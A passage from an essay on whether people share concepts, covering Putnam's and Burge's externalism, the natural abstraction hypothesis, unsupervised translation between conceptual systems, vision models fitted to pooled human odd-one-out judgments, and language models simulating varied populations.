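In 1983 the philosopher Georges Rey similarly distinguished a concept, which people share, from each person's conception of it. Hampton's chapter in the book edited by Marques and Wikforss gives the main argument that people share concepts. Suppose Ana says that penguins are heavy and Ben says they are light. If they meant different things by "penguin", they wouldn't be disagreeing. Since they do disagree, the argument goes, they must share the concept. This is a good argument, but it only requires that they refer to the same birds, which they could do without storing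 the same information about them.

If the information in Ben's head doesn't make his word refer to penguins, something else must. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends partly on other people and partly on the world itself. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he deferred to people who could. To show the world's role, he imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone on Earth and their exact double on the other planet would mean different liquids by "water", even if everything in their heads was the same.

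Tyler Burge applied a similar idea in 1979 to people who partly misunderstand a word. In his example, a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge argued that the patient had the concept of arthritis all along. Otherwise his original belief would have been about some other condition, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

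Putnam's view works well for penguins. People's conceptions may differ on whether penguins are heavy, or more like whales than chickens, but biologists can say which birds are penguins. Hampton mentions that many psychology students seem to think spiders are insects. On Putnam's view, these students have the right concept of a spider but a false belief about it.

But the distinction doesn't make the differences any smaller. To predict what Ben will say about penguins, a machine needs information about his conception of them, even if he and Ana share a concept.

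### Words without experts

Deference helps less with most other words. Hampton argues that words whose reference depends on scientific facts are relatively rare in everyday conversation, and that even biological and medical words often have a looser everyday meaning. Most words depend instead on how a community uses them.

Even experts sometimes decide where a concept's boundary lies rather than discover it. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to reclassify Pluto as a dwarf planet, which changed both the definition of "planet" and which objects the word refers to. In psychiatry, experts still disagree widely about how to classify mental disorders, so someone who wants to defer to them has to choose which experts to follow.

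Scientists can't discover whether bookends are furniture. The people who counted darts but not hiking as a sport also differed in extension from those who did the opposite, so we can't say that the two groups had different ideas about the same set of activities. Perhaps the wider community's usage determines what "sport" refers to, but it is hard to see how usage could settle cases that divide the community. People may not even have a fixed boundary of their own. In one of Hampton's studies, 10% of people called a mushroom a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit, yet half agreed that it was "either a fruit or a vegetable".

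Moral words are harder still. Suppose Ana thinks fairness requires dividing a bonus equally, and Ben thinks it requires dividing it in proportion to hours worked. John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people with rival conceptions of justice can still share the concept, because they agree that institutions should not distinguish arbitrarily between people and should balance competing claims properly. This explains how Ana and Ben can argue about fairness without talking past each other. But the shared concept isn't enough for a machine to divide the bonus fairly, because the concept doesn't specify which distinctions are arbitrary. The same problem arises with "harm" if two people agree that harming someone makes them worse off but disagree about whether offending them does.

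### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the structure of the world explains much of the agreement in concepts that Putnam attributed to experts. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, there are a limited number of useful ways to summarize the world's details, and most learners, human or machine, will find roughly the same ones. If he is right, a capable machine would form a concept of a tree without anyone teaching it, and its builders would mainly have to work out which internal concept matches the word "tree".

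One of his arguments is that children learn words from very few examples. Roads and Love (2019) report in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* that children know 200 to 300 words on average by the age of two. They also describe a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. If someone points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", the word could mean the animal, its ears, the colour of its fur or the grass it is eating.

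Without a head start, a child would face too many possible meanings to learn a word from a few examples. Twenty animals can form 2²⁰, or about a million, different groups, and a new word could name any of them. Learning whether the word applies to one animal rules out half of the remaining groups, so 131,072 are left after three examples. A child who usually guesses right after three examples must therefore have started with a short list of likely meanings that included the adult's.

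This is decent evidence that people divide up familiar objects in similar ways before they learn the words. It is weaker evidence that they share prototypes, because a child can learn to apply "penguin" to the right birds without sharing the adult's view of how penguins resemble whales. Children also make mistakes, such as calling every four-legged animal a dog. Three examples would be unlikely to teach anyone what "fair" means.

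The hypothesis builds on the idea that most details of a system don't matter at a distance. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters to them from its temperature, pressure and volume. In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth defined a *natural latent* as a summary that meets two conditions. For two large groups of penguins, the summary would be the general facts about penguins. The first condition is that once you know these facts, observing one group tells you nothing more about the other. The second is that you could work out these facts from either group alone.

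Suppose Ana and Ben each have a summary that meets both conditions. Ben could work out his summary from either group alone, so it contains only information that the two groups have in common. Ana's summary accounts for everything the groups have in common, so it must determine Ben's. By the same reasoning, Ben's summary determines Ana's. The two summaries therefore contain the same information, even if Ana and Ben express it differently. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of this result for summaries that meet the conditions only approximately.

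The theorem assumes that Ana and Ben assign the same probabilities to what they might observe, which they may not do if one of them has only seen penguins in cartoons. Even if they do, the theorem doesn't imply that they will judge similarity alike. Suppose each of them gives every animal one number for its body and another for its habitat. Ana puts the chicken at (0, 0), the penguin at (0, 1) and the whale at (2, 1), so for her the penguin is 1 from the chicken and 2 from the whale. Ben's habitat numbers are five times Ana's, so for him the penguin is 5 from the chicken and still 2 from the whale. Either of them could calculate the other's numbers exactly, but they would give opposite answers in the Berkeley experiment. So the hypothesis could be true and people could still differ in the way the experiment found.

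In a 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorems available at the time didn't establish its main claims and that it had little experimental support. The theorem about natural latents answers part of this objection, but it applies only where natural latents exist and both learners use them. Researchers have to find out by experiment how often that happens. Games are a difficult case, because it isn't obvious what summary, once known, would make chess uninformative about poker.

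Another objection is that people's concepts depend on what they need to do. Traditional navigators in the Pacific track a voyage by imagining how a third island, off to one side, moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency stop, although it is sometimes imaginary. Wentworth replies that people's goals affect which abstractions they choose, but not which ones are available. He expects the available ones to be roughly discrete, with nothing between the concept of a tree and some slightly different concept. The Berkeley clusters don't establish this, because the model would have produced clusters even if people's concepts varied smoothly.

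The best-known test of a similar idea involves machines. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models became more capable, they became more similar in which items they represent as close together, though their similarity scores remained far below the maximum. The models might have converged because they learned about the same world, but they may also have converged on what people choose to record, since people took the photographs and wrote the text they learned from. Either way, similarity between models doesn't show that one model's concepts would fit every person.

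### Translating from relations alone

Even if two people's individual concepts differ, the relations among each person's concepts may be similar enough to match the concepts up. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, developed this idea in response to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that we can't explain shared concepts by saying that people's concepts are merely similar. Suppose two people have similar concepts of George Washington because they share many beliefs about him. The explanation relies on identity after all if those beliefs are identical, and it is circular if they are merely similar. Goldstone and Rogosky avoid this problem by comparing only the distances between concepts within each person's system, never one person's beliefs directly with another's.

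For example, Ana places the chicken at a distance of 2 from the penguin, the penguin 6 from the whale and the chicken 9 from the whale. Another speaker, whose language we don't know, places X 3 from Y, Y 7 from Z and X 10 from Z. There are six ways to match the three words with the three animals. If X is the chicken, Y the penguin and Z the whale, each distance differs from Ana's by 1, and the squared differences add up to 3. For the next best match, they add up to 21. So we can translate the words without seeing what the speaker points at.

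This fails if the pattern is symmetric. Suppose both people put the penguin 5 from the chicken and 5 from the whale, with the chicken and the whale 9 apart. Swapping the chicken and the whale leaves every distance unchanged, so we can't tell from the distances which is which. If all three animals were 5 apart, all six ways of matching one person's animals to the other's would fit perfectly.

Disagreement can cause the same problem even without symmetry. The table compares Ana's earlier ratings of four animals with Ben's, first with the animals matched correctly, then with Ana's chicken matched to Ben's whale and her whale to his chicken.

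| Ana's pair | Ana | Ben, correct match | Ben, chicken and whale swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| chicken, penguin | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| salmon, whale | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| penguin, salmon | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| penguin, whale | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| chicken, salmon | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| chicken, whale | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of squared differences from Ana | | 51 | 51 |

The other 22 matches all score worse, so the correct match ties for best with one that pairs chickens with whales. One shared label would break the tie. If we knew that Ana and Ben both use "chicken" for chickens, the correct match would have the best score, 51, compared with 57 for the runner-up.

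Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program to find such matches. It gives every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other a strength between 0 and 1, starting at about 0.5. A pairing grows stronger if its two concepts lie at similar distances from other concepts that the program has begun to pair. It grows weaker if either concept also has a strong pairing with another concept. The program can often resolve cases where two concepts have the same set of distances, because it works out all the pairings together.

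They tested the program by placing points at random in a square and making a copy with every point slightly displaced. With a displacement of 0.3%, the program matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74% with five, and 92% with fifteen. Larger systems are easier to translate because each concept has more relations that distinguish it. With a displacement of 0.6%, however, the program matched all fifteen points in only 17% of trials. If the percentages refer to the width of the square, the original and displaced coordinates would still correlate at about 0.9998, so the two systems differed far less than psychologists find that people's concepts do.

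The program's formula is partly responsible for this fragility. The support that one pair of distances gives to another is e^(−*d*), where *d* is the difference between them, so a difference of 3 units in a square 1,000 units wide reduces the support to 5%. Outside information helps a great deal. With fifteen points and a displacement of 0.6%, the program found 31% of the correct pairings. Giving it one correct pairing at the start raised this far above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if the help had been limited to that pair. People who already share most of their vocabulary have many such pairings.

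Roads and Love looked for the same kind of structure in real data. They built separate systems of concepts from text, images and audio, based on which things tend to occur together, and compared the systems' similarity matrices under many possible ways of matching their concepts. With 300 concepts, the accuracy of a match between text and images had a correlation of 0.98 with how well the matrices fitted. With ten concepts, the correlation was only 0.16. Small sets of concepts that children learn early were easier to align than small random sets, which may help children with Quine's puzzle.

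These results show that the information needed for translation exists, but Roads and Love left open how a learner could efficiently search the possible matches, which number 3.6 million for only ten concepts. The correct match also doesn't always fit best. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, worsened the fit by only 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for swapping a fruit with a concept from another group, such as a musical instrument. Relations can therefore place a word in roughly the right area more easily than they can identify the exact concept. Roads and Love also compared different kinds of data rather than different people.

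Later studies have used *optimal transport*, a mathematical method that finds the best way to match one set of items to another. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the distance between items *i* and *j* in one system, and *D*′ₖₗ the distance between *k* and *l* in the other. The method looks for weights Γ, where Γᵢₖ is how strongly item *i* corresponds to item *k*, that minimize

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

This is the calculation in the table above, except that an item can be divided between several partners.

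Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They averaged similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness, and asked two language models to rate the colours. The last column shows the share of colours the method matched correctly without using their labels. Guessing would match about 1%.

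| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB, a mathematical model of colour | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB had similar correlations, but only GPT-4's ratings could be translated colour by colour. So ratings can have a fairly high alignment score and still fail to match on individual items. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* reports a milder version of this, in which people's visual judgments of materials matched their verbal descriptions by broad category but not item by item.

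As with typicality ratings, averaging limits what the colour results can show about individuals. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, found that colour ratings from groups of people with typical colour vision could be aligned with one another without labels. One of the researchers acknowledged in a University of Tokyo press release that aligning groups provides no information about individual differences.

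People can also communicate when their concepts can't be matched without labels. Colour-blind people, for example, can talk about traffic lights with everyone else because they share the word "red" and can ask when they are unsure.

### The same birds, different inferences

Suppose Ana and Ben hear that penguins have caught a new virus. Ana worries about chickens, because she expects animals with similar bodies to catch the same diseases. Ben worries about seals, because they swim in the same water as penguins. Both understand the word "penguin", and so would a machine that connected it to the right birds. But if the machine used Ana's judgments of which animals are similar to penguins to predict which animals Ben wanted to protect, it would wrongly pick chickens over seals.

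A mapping can therefore pick out the same things as a person and still fail to predict what that person infers about them. Deference to experts, natural abstractions and matching relations all give some reason to expect a mapping to pick out the same things, at least for categories like birds and trees, but none of them guarantees that it will predict the person's inferences. The Sicilian students' ratings suggested that even the examples a person chooses are a poor guide to the rest of their concept.

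How much this matters depends on what the machine has to do. To count the penguins in a photograph, it only needs to find the right birds. But to follow an instruction such as "keep the penguin with similar animals", it also needs to identify whether the speaker means an aviary or a pool. Testing it on labelled photographs won't show whether it can do this.

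## Vision models fitted to average human judgments

Engineers who want a machine to judge similarity as people do can train it on people's judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this with several vision models, programs that turn an image into an embedding. The training made the models much better at predicting human judgments and also better at recognising images. But the human data pooled the answers of more than 12,000 people, and each finished model has one set of distances for everybody. In that sense each model is a single mapping, although it starts from pictures instead of words.

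### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the other two. If the pictures show a chicken, a penguin and a whale, someone who picks the whale has judged the chicken and the penguin to be the most similar pair. The task has no rating scale, so people can't differ in how they use one.

The answers came from THINGS, a public collection with one photograph for each of 1,854 objects. 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers, or about 380 each. The objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, so one person judging a triplet every five seconds, day and night, would need about 168 years. Pooling people's answers makes the task manageable. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1.46 million pooled answers were enough to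 build an embedding that predicted new answers almost as well as the variation in people's answers allows.

A vision model can do the same task. Researchers calculate the similarity *S* of each pair of images by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two embeddings and adding up the results. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. For images *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *i* and *j* are the most similar pair is

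e^(*S*ᵢⱼ) / (e^(*S*ᵢⱼ) + e^(*S*ᵢₖ) + e^(*S*ⱼₖ)).

If the similarity is 2 for chicken and penguin, 1 for penguin and whale, and 0 for chicken and whale, then the whale is the odd one out with probability 0.67, the chicken with probability 0.24 and the penguin with probability 0.09.

### From one teacher to ten million triplets

Muttenthaler and colleagues began with SigLIP, a model trained on images and their accompanying text. Its choices matched people's 44.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They kept SigLIP unchanged and sought a transformation of its embeddings that would fit the human answers better. Each embedding *x* becomes *Wx* + *b*, where *W* is a table of 1,152 by 1,152 weights and *b* shifts every embedding by the same amount. The weights can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix them together. If one direction tracked an animal's habitat, for example,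 stretching it would make the penguin more similar to the whale. A penalty keeps *W* close to a plain rescaling to preserve SigLIP's fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog.

Only one person judged each triplet in the main THINGS data, so those data don't show directly whether other people would have agreed. The researchers therefore used VICE, a statistical method that gives each object a range of plausible positions instead of a single point, based on all the triplets in which the object appears. They drew 50 samples from these ranges and averaged the results to estimate how opinion would split on each triplet, for example 60%, 30% and 10%. They then fitted *W* and *b* to these estimated splits rather than directly to the answers, and SigLIP's match with people's answers rose to 61.7%.

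An estimated split could reflect referential ambiguity or conceptual diversity. VICE can't distinguish between the two because its data contain no repeated answers from the same person.

The transformed SigLIP then became a *teacher*, a model whose outputs other models learn to copy. Muttenthaler and colleagues used its embeddings to sort the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They then trained a range of other vision models, the *students*, to reproduce these probabilities. No person judged these triplets, so the students learned about human similarity only through the teacher and also learned its errors.

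### What improved

Before fitting, one of the student models, a standard image classifier, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fitting, it placed lizards closer to other animals. More generally, images from the same everyday category tended to move closer together, and images from different broad categories, such as animals and plants, moved apart.

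The students also became better at ordinary tasks. They improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when learning a new category from a single labelled picture. Their accuracy on a set of photographs that vision models usually misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So the pooled judgments contain information about the world that the models had missed, and someone building a model might want it even if they had no interest in how people think.

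To test the students on new human judgments, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. Each triplet showed three images, either all from different categories, all from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and the researchers counted the majority's choice as correct.

| Images in the triplet | Students before fitting | Students after fitting | Human agreement |
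|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1 to 57.4% | 65.7 to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category | 46.0 to 62.9% | 58.9 to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4 to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(The 93.7% is probably a misprint for 92.7%, since the paper also says that fitting improved this model by 0.62% to reach 93.2%.)

The largest gains were on triplets whose images came from three different categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model at the time of the test, did only about as well as or slightly better on Levels than the better vision models had done before fitting.

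### How a model can beat the noise ceiling

In two rows of the table, the best student models score higher than people do because of how the researchers calculated the two figures. The result seems impossible if human agreement is a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach.

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by setting one person's answer aside and checking whether it matches the most popular answer among everyone else. They repeat this for each person and average the results. Suppose 30 people judge a triplet, and 18 choose the whale, 9 the chicken and 3 the penguin. Only the 18 who chose the whale match the most popular answer among the others, so the score is 60%. With this many people, the score is the share who gave the most popular answer. In a separate part of THINGS, about thirty people each judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior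 Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, calculated a ceiling of 67.8% from these answers, close to the 66.7% that Muttenthaler and colleagues use.

On THINGS, the test compares a model's choice with one person's answer, so this ceiling limits the model's score. Fitting raised SigLIP's score, which had been a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling, to 85% of the way.

Levels compares the model with the majority of five people instead. Suppose that 60% of all people would choose the whale and 40% the chicken, and that a model always chooses the whale. It would match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but it would match the majority of five random people 68% of the time. One of those five people would match the majority of the other four only 53% of the time, counting a tie as half a match, because that person may be in the minority and because four people are a poor guide to what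 most people think. The model therefore beats the human figure by 15 points just by always giving the more popular answer.

Muttenthaler and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Their student models were closer to the average human response than the participants were to one another. That is an achievement, but it doesn't mean the models would agree with any given person more than 61.9% of the time.

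Levels also shows that the ceiling depends on which images are compared. It was 89% when two of the three images came from the same category and 62% when all three came from different categories, which may leave no obvious odd one out. The two-thirds figure for THINGS comes from triplets of randomly chosen objects, so it doesn't mean that people share two thirds of their concepts.

The term "noise ceiling" can also mislead, because it implies that all variation above the ceiling is noise. The calculation uses one answer per person and counts any disagreement with the majority as a miss, whether the person clicked carelessly or has long thought of penguins as sea animals. Some of the variation above the ceiling may be predictable if you know who is answering.

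### The limit on one answer for everybody

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a share *p* of people choose the first. A mapping that always gives the first answer matches a randomly chosen person with probability *p*, and one that always gives the second matches with probability 1 − *p*. The best fixed answer therefore matches with probability

max(*p*, 1 − *p*),

which is 0.60 when *p* is 0.6. Varying the answer at random doesn't help. A mapping that gave the first answer 60% of the time, in imitation of the population, would match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. For a whole set of questions, the limit is the average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*) over the questions. More data or a larger model can help to find the popular answers, but can't raise the limit.

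How much better a person-specific mapping could do depends on why people disagree. If everyone is undecided and picks the first answer 60% of the time, knowing who is answering doesn't help, and a person-specific mapping can also be right at most 60% of the time. If people have settled views and repeat their answers 88% of the time, as in the Berkeley study, a mapping that reused each person's earlier answer would be right 88% of the time. With enough repeated answers to work out each person's settled view, it could reach about 94%, because slips in earlier answers would no longer cause errors and only slips in the new answer would.

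Some of the disagreement in Levels is probably referential ambiguity, which no mapping could predict. People tend to respond more slowly when they are unsure, while people with firm but different views would presumably answer quickly. After fitting, the students' uncertainty about triplets from three different categories had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's response times, compared with less than 0.2 before. The students had learned from the fitting which triplets people disagree about, so individuals seem to hesitate over those triplets too. But with a correlation of only 0.5, conceptual diversity could also explain much of the disagreement.

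### A majority that nobody belongs to

With several questions, the most popular answer to each one may form a combination that nobody holds. Suppose people fall into three equal groups that disagree about which of three household objects are furniture. A 1 means yes and a 0 means no.

| | Lamp | Rug | Bookends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
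| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each object, two thirds of people say it is furniture, so the best fixed answer to every question is yes. This majority mapping, (1, 1, 1), agrees with each person on two of the three objects but matches nobody's full set of answers. Everyone thinks that exactly one of the objects isn't furniture, but the mapping labels all three as furniture.

A builder could instead copy group A's answers. That mapping would be completely right for a third of people but would match each of the other groups on only one question in three, so average agreement would be 5/9, or 56%. Whether to use the majority's answers or a real person's therefore depends on the purpose. The majority mapping is better if each answer matters separately. If a single wrong answer makes the whole task fail, copying group A is better, because it works for a third of people while the majority mapping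 works for none.

### What the limit does not cover

The limit applies when a fixed mapping gives the same single answer for everyone and is tested on whether that answer matches an individual's. Other kinds of mapping can avoid this limit.

A model could predict how people's answers are distributed. "Two thirds of people count a lamp as furniture" can be exactly right, however divided people are. But a separate percentage for each question isn't enough to recover the groups. If two thirds of people accepted each object and the answers were independent, 8/27 of people, or about 30%, would accept all three, but nobody does. The model would need to predict how common each combination of answers is.

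A machine acting for one person still needs to know which combination applies to them, but it can use the distribution to choose what to ask. If the person says that bookends aren't furniture, they must be in group A, and the machine can fill in the other two answers. If they say that bookends are furniture, the machine needs to ask one more question to tell whether they are in group B or C.

A model can also take the person as an input, without needing a separate representation of every object for each person. INDSCAL, a variant of multidimensional scaling that appears in the earlier survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, places the objects on the same dimensions for everyone but lets each person weight the dimensions differently. Ana and Ben could then share one map of the animals, but habitat would affect the distances between animals more for Ben than for Ana. Context can be an input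 in the same way, so that "beverage" covers different drinks at breakfast and in a bar.

The fitted vision models learned from estimated splits of opinion, so their probabilities can reflect that people are divided over a triplet. But those probabilities stay the same regardless of who is looking at the pictures and why. The researchers acknowledge that their models don't account for context and that human representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. They also doubt that a perfect match with people would always be desirable, since human judgment has flaws and contradictions.

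### Why average at all

Averaging is the right way to handle disagreement that is only noise. Suppose everybody shares the same view of a triplet but is unsure enough to express it only 60% of the time. A majority vote of five people then matches that view 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 29 people matches it about 86% of the time. But votes come out the same way when 60% of people have one settled view and 40% have another, so the result doesn't show whether voting has removed noise or overruled two people in five.

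Pooling also brings out what people have in common. Neuroscientists align different people's brain responses in a shared space partly because this strengthens a signal that may be too faint to see in one person. People's similarity judgments overlap considerably. The embedding that Hebart and colleagues derived from the first 1.46 million answers had 49 interpretable dimensions, such as how colourful or animal-related an object is, and the larger dataset supported 66. These dimensions are a good starting point for describing any one person's judgments, though a dimension that matters to only a few people would hardly show up in the embedding.

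The best evidence for averaging is another test in the vision study. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at cases where a fitted model gave different answers from a comparison model without the human-aligned training, which relied more on superficial features of style. Every participant agreed with the fitted model more often.

This is compatible with the limit. In the furniture example, a mapping that rejected all three objects would match each person on one question in three. Replacing it with the majority mapping would double everyone's score, although nobody holds the majority's combination of views. A pooled mapping can be an improvement for every user if the machine starts far enough from all of them. Putting lizards with plants is wrong for both Ana and Ben, so pooled data can correct it without favoring either of them. Differences between people begin to matter once the machine no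 longer makes mistakes like that.

### Fitted models become more alike

A high score may not mean that a fitted model organises objects as people do. Avitan and Golan tested whether it does, using simulated participants for whom they knew the right answer.

They fitted a table of weights to each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million THINGS answers and a method close to the one that produced the teacher. They also adjusted how randomly each model answered, so that its simulated answers varied as much as people's do. They then used one fitted model in place of the human population to generate answers to new triplets. Starting again from the original embeddings, they refitted all 20 models to these answers, including the model that had generated them. If predictive accuracy identifies the right representation, the model that generated the answers should predict new ones best.

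With a few thousand triplets, the right model won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random choice. It won less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, which is typical of smaller experiments, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Some models won repeatedly when they shouldn't have, especially a version of CLIP, which, like SigLIP, learned from images and captions. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights made no difference.

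The main reason is that fitting changes the models so much. Before fitting, the correlations between different models' tables of distances were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Afterwards the tables were much more alike, and all had moved towards the geometry of VICE. The models' scores on real human answers also moved closer together, from a range of 36.9% to 53.7% without fitting to a range of 50.7% to 59.6% with it. The models that had moved furthest were the hardest to identify from the answers they generated. Muttenthaler and colleagues saw the same convergence in their student models and attribute it to a better match with the hierarchy of human categories.

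Both accounts are probably right, but the convergence doesn't show that people share one geometry. The models all learned from the same pooled answers, so they would have moved towards the same compromise even if people had been split into two camps that disagreed about every sea bird. By contrast, the models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* converged without being fitted to similarity judgments. Because pooling hides disagreement, a builder can't recover the variety in human judgments by fitting different models to the same pool and comparing them. Researchers also lose variety when they use language models in place of a varied group of people.

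Avitan and Golan are mainly concerned with using models to explain the mind, and they accept that accurate prediction can be useful whatever produces it. For an engineer, the more practical worry is that models with different internal organisation may score alike on familiar kinds of images but differently on unfamiliar ones. The vision study is somewhat reassuring, because its students also improved on similarity ratings and other judgments from experiments not used in the fitting. Making the fit less flexible makes the models easier to tell apart but lowers accuracy. The version of CLIP tested, for instance, matched 47.8% of human answers without fitting, 55.8% when each number in its embedding got a single weight, and 59.6% with the full table. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on stimuli for which their predictions differ, and using what is known about differences between individuals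 to decide how much flexibility to allow.

### Testing against people instead of their average

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, object to using average human judgments as the target. Foundation models are large models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Researchers typically train them on aggregate data and compare them with average human performance. Shah and colleagues attribute this practice to experimental psychologists' preference for averages. They argue that researchers who show only a group-level match risk overstating how widely it holds. In their view, a model should have to explain how answers vary between individuals, groups, ages and contexts.

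They also warn that a model can fit the data well overall and still fail on the few comparisons that distinguish one theory from another. Most triplets in THINGS contain unrelated objects, and very few resemble the choice between a penguin, a chicken and a whale, which separates people who think of bodies from people who think of habitats.

Their paper argues about method and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't establish how much individual difference the average leaves out in any particular case. For the vision models, scoring each participant separately could give part of the answer. An average of 61.7% could mean that the teacher matches everyone about equally well, or that it matches some people 68% of the time and others 55%. If a person's score were based on 380 answers kept out of the fitting, its standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If everyone's true score were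 the same, about 95% of people would score between 57% and 67%. A wider spread would show that the mapping matches some people better than others.

A low score could also come from carelessness, so the researchers would need to repeat some triplets for each person before attributing the score to an unusual concept.

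## Language models asked to stand in for a varied population

Some social scientists want to use language models in place of human participants in polls, user tests and psychology experiments, because a model can answer thousands of questions in the time it takes to recruit one person. A single model would then have to reproduce the variety in many people's answers. Murthy and colleagues tested whether models can do this for concepts. They gave ten models the Berkeley study's similarity task and a second task, choosing which colour goes with a word.

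### Making many people out of one model

All ten models had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than today's leading models. Murthy and colleagues simulated people in two ways.

One way was to put text before each question. A persona prompt might tell the model that it was a 45-year-old Hispanic woman from a town in Ohio who works as a nurse, with each detail chosen at random. For comparison, the researchers also used the first sentence of a random Wikipedia article, and similar sentences with the words shuffled.

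The other way was to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. Suppose a model gives "chicken" a probability of 0.8 and "whale" 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.67 and 0.33.

A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but it can't create different people. Without a persona, every simulated person is the same model with the same probabilities, so their answers differ only by chance.

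### Separating conceptual diversity from noise

The colour task comes from a 2022 experiment in which people saw a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and clicked on whichever of 88 colours they most associated with it, twice for each word. Murthy and colleagues asked the models about the same 199 words, also twice per word, for each of 150 simulated people. The models answered with the six-digit codes that web pages use for colours.

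The researchers measured the distance between colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. For each word, they compared the distance between one person's two choices with the average distance between different people's choices. The table shows why both measurements are necessary, using three invented populations who choose between a yellow and a blue 100 units apart.

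| Population | Same person, twice | Two different people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always picks yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone tosses a coin each time | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half always pick yellow, half always pick blue | 0 | 50 | 35 |

The coin-tossers and the divided population give the same mix of answers, half yellow and half blue, but only the divided population has conceptual diversity. The score is

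|Δ*E*(internal) − Δ*E*(population)| / √2,

where Δ*E*(internal) is the first distance in the table and Δ*E*(population) is the second. Dividing by √2 gives the distance of a point from the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. The average human score was 15.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units between the two distances.

The formula printed in the paper has a problem, because it takes the absolute gap for each person and then averages over people. Each coin-tosser's two choices are either 0 or 100 units apart, so every coin-tosser is 50 units from the population's figure. The coin-tossers would then score 35, the same as the divided population, and the measure would fail to distinguish the two groups, which is its purpose. Murthy and colleagues may have averaged over people first in their own calculation. Their graphs support the same conclusion without the formula. People's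 choices mostly varied more between people than within one person, while every model's results lay close to the diagonal.

### Variety without groups

No model came near the human score of 15.82. Models and people both associated "tomato" strongly with red, but for "optimism" people chose many colours and the models only a few. The models' choices for abstract words, such as gold for "fame" and green for "jealousy", were usually easy to understand, so they may reflect common pairings in text. For at least one word, "skin", some of the models gave a wider range than people, who mostly chose lighter tones.

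In the similarity task, the researchers ran the simulated people's answers through the Berkeley clustering model to estimate the probability that a word had more than one concept in the population. The probability was very low for most models and words. According to the detailed results, a few models without preference training (explained below) reached the human level, but the paper's conclusion says that none did. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025), a summary for general readers, repeats both statements.

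Any two simulated people disagreed about as often as two real people do, or more often, but their disagreements had little structure. If ninety people answer every question at random, the clustering model will tend to put them all in one cluster, because a single cluster whose members split evenly on each question fits their answers.

Real people's concepts varied more for politicians than for animals, but the models' concepts mostly did not. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers pay particular attention to political topics during preference training. If that were the cause, models without that training should have shown the extra variation, but the paper reports only a few exceptions to the overall pattern. A simpler explanation for the results with persona prompts is that the personas didn't include any political views, and a nurse from Ohio could hold almost any opinion of Joe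 Biden.

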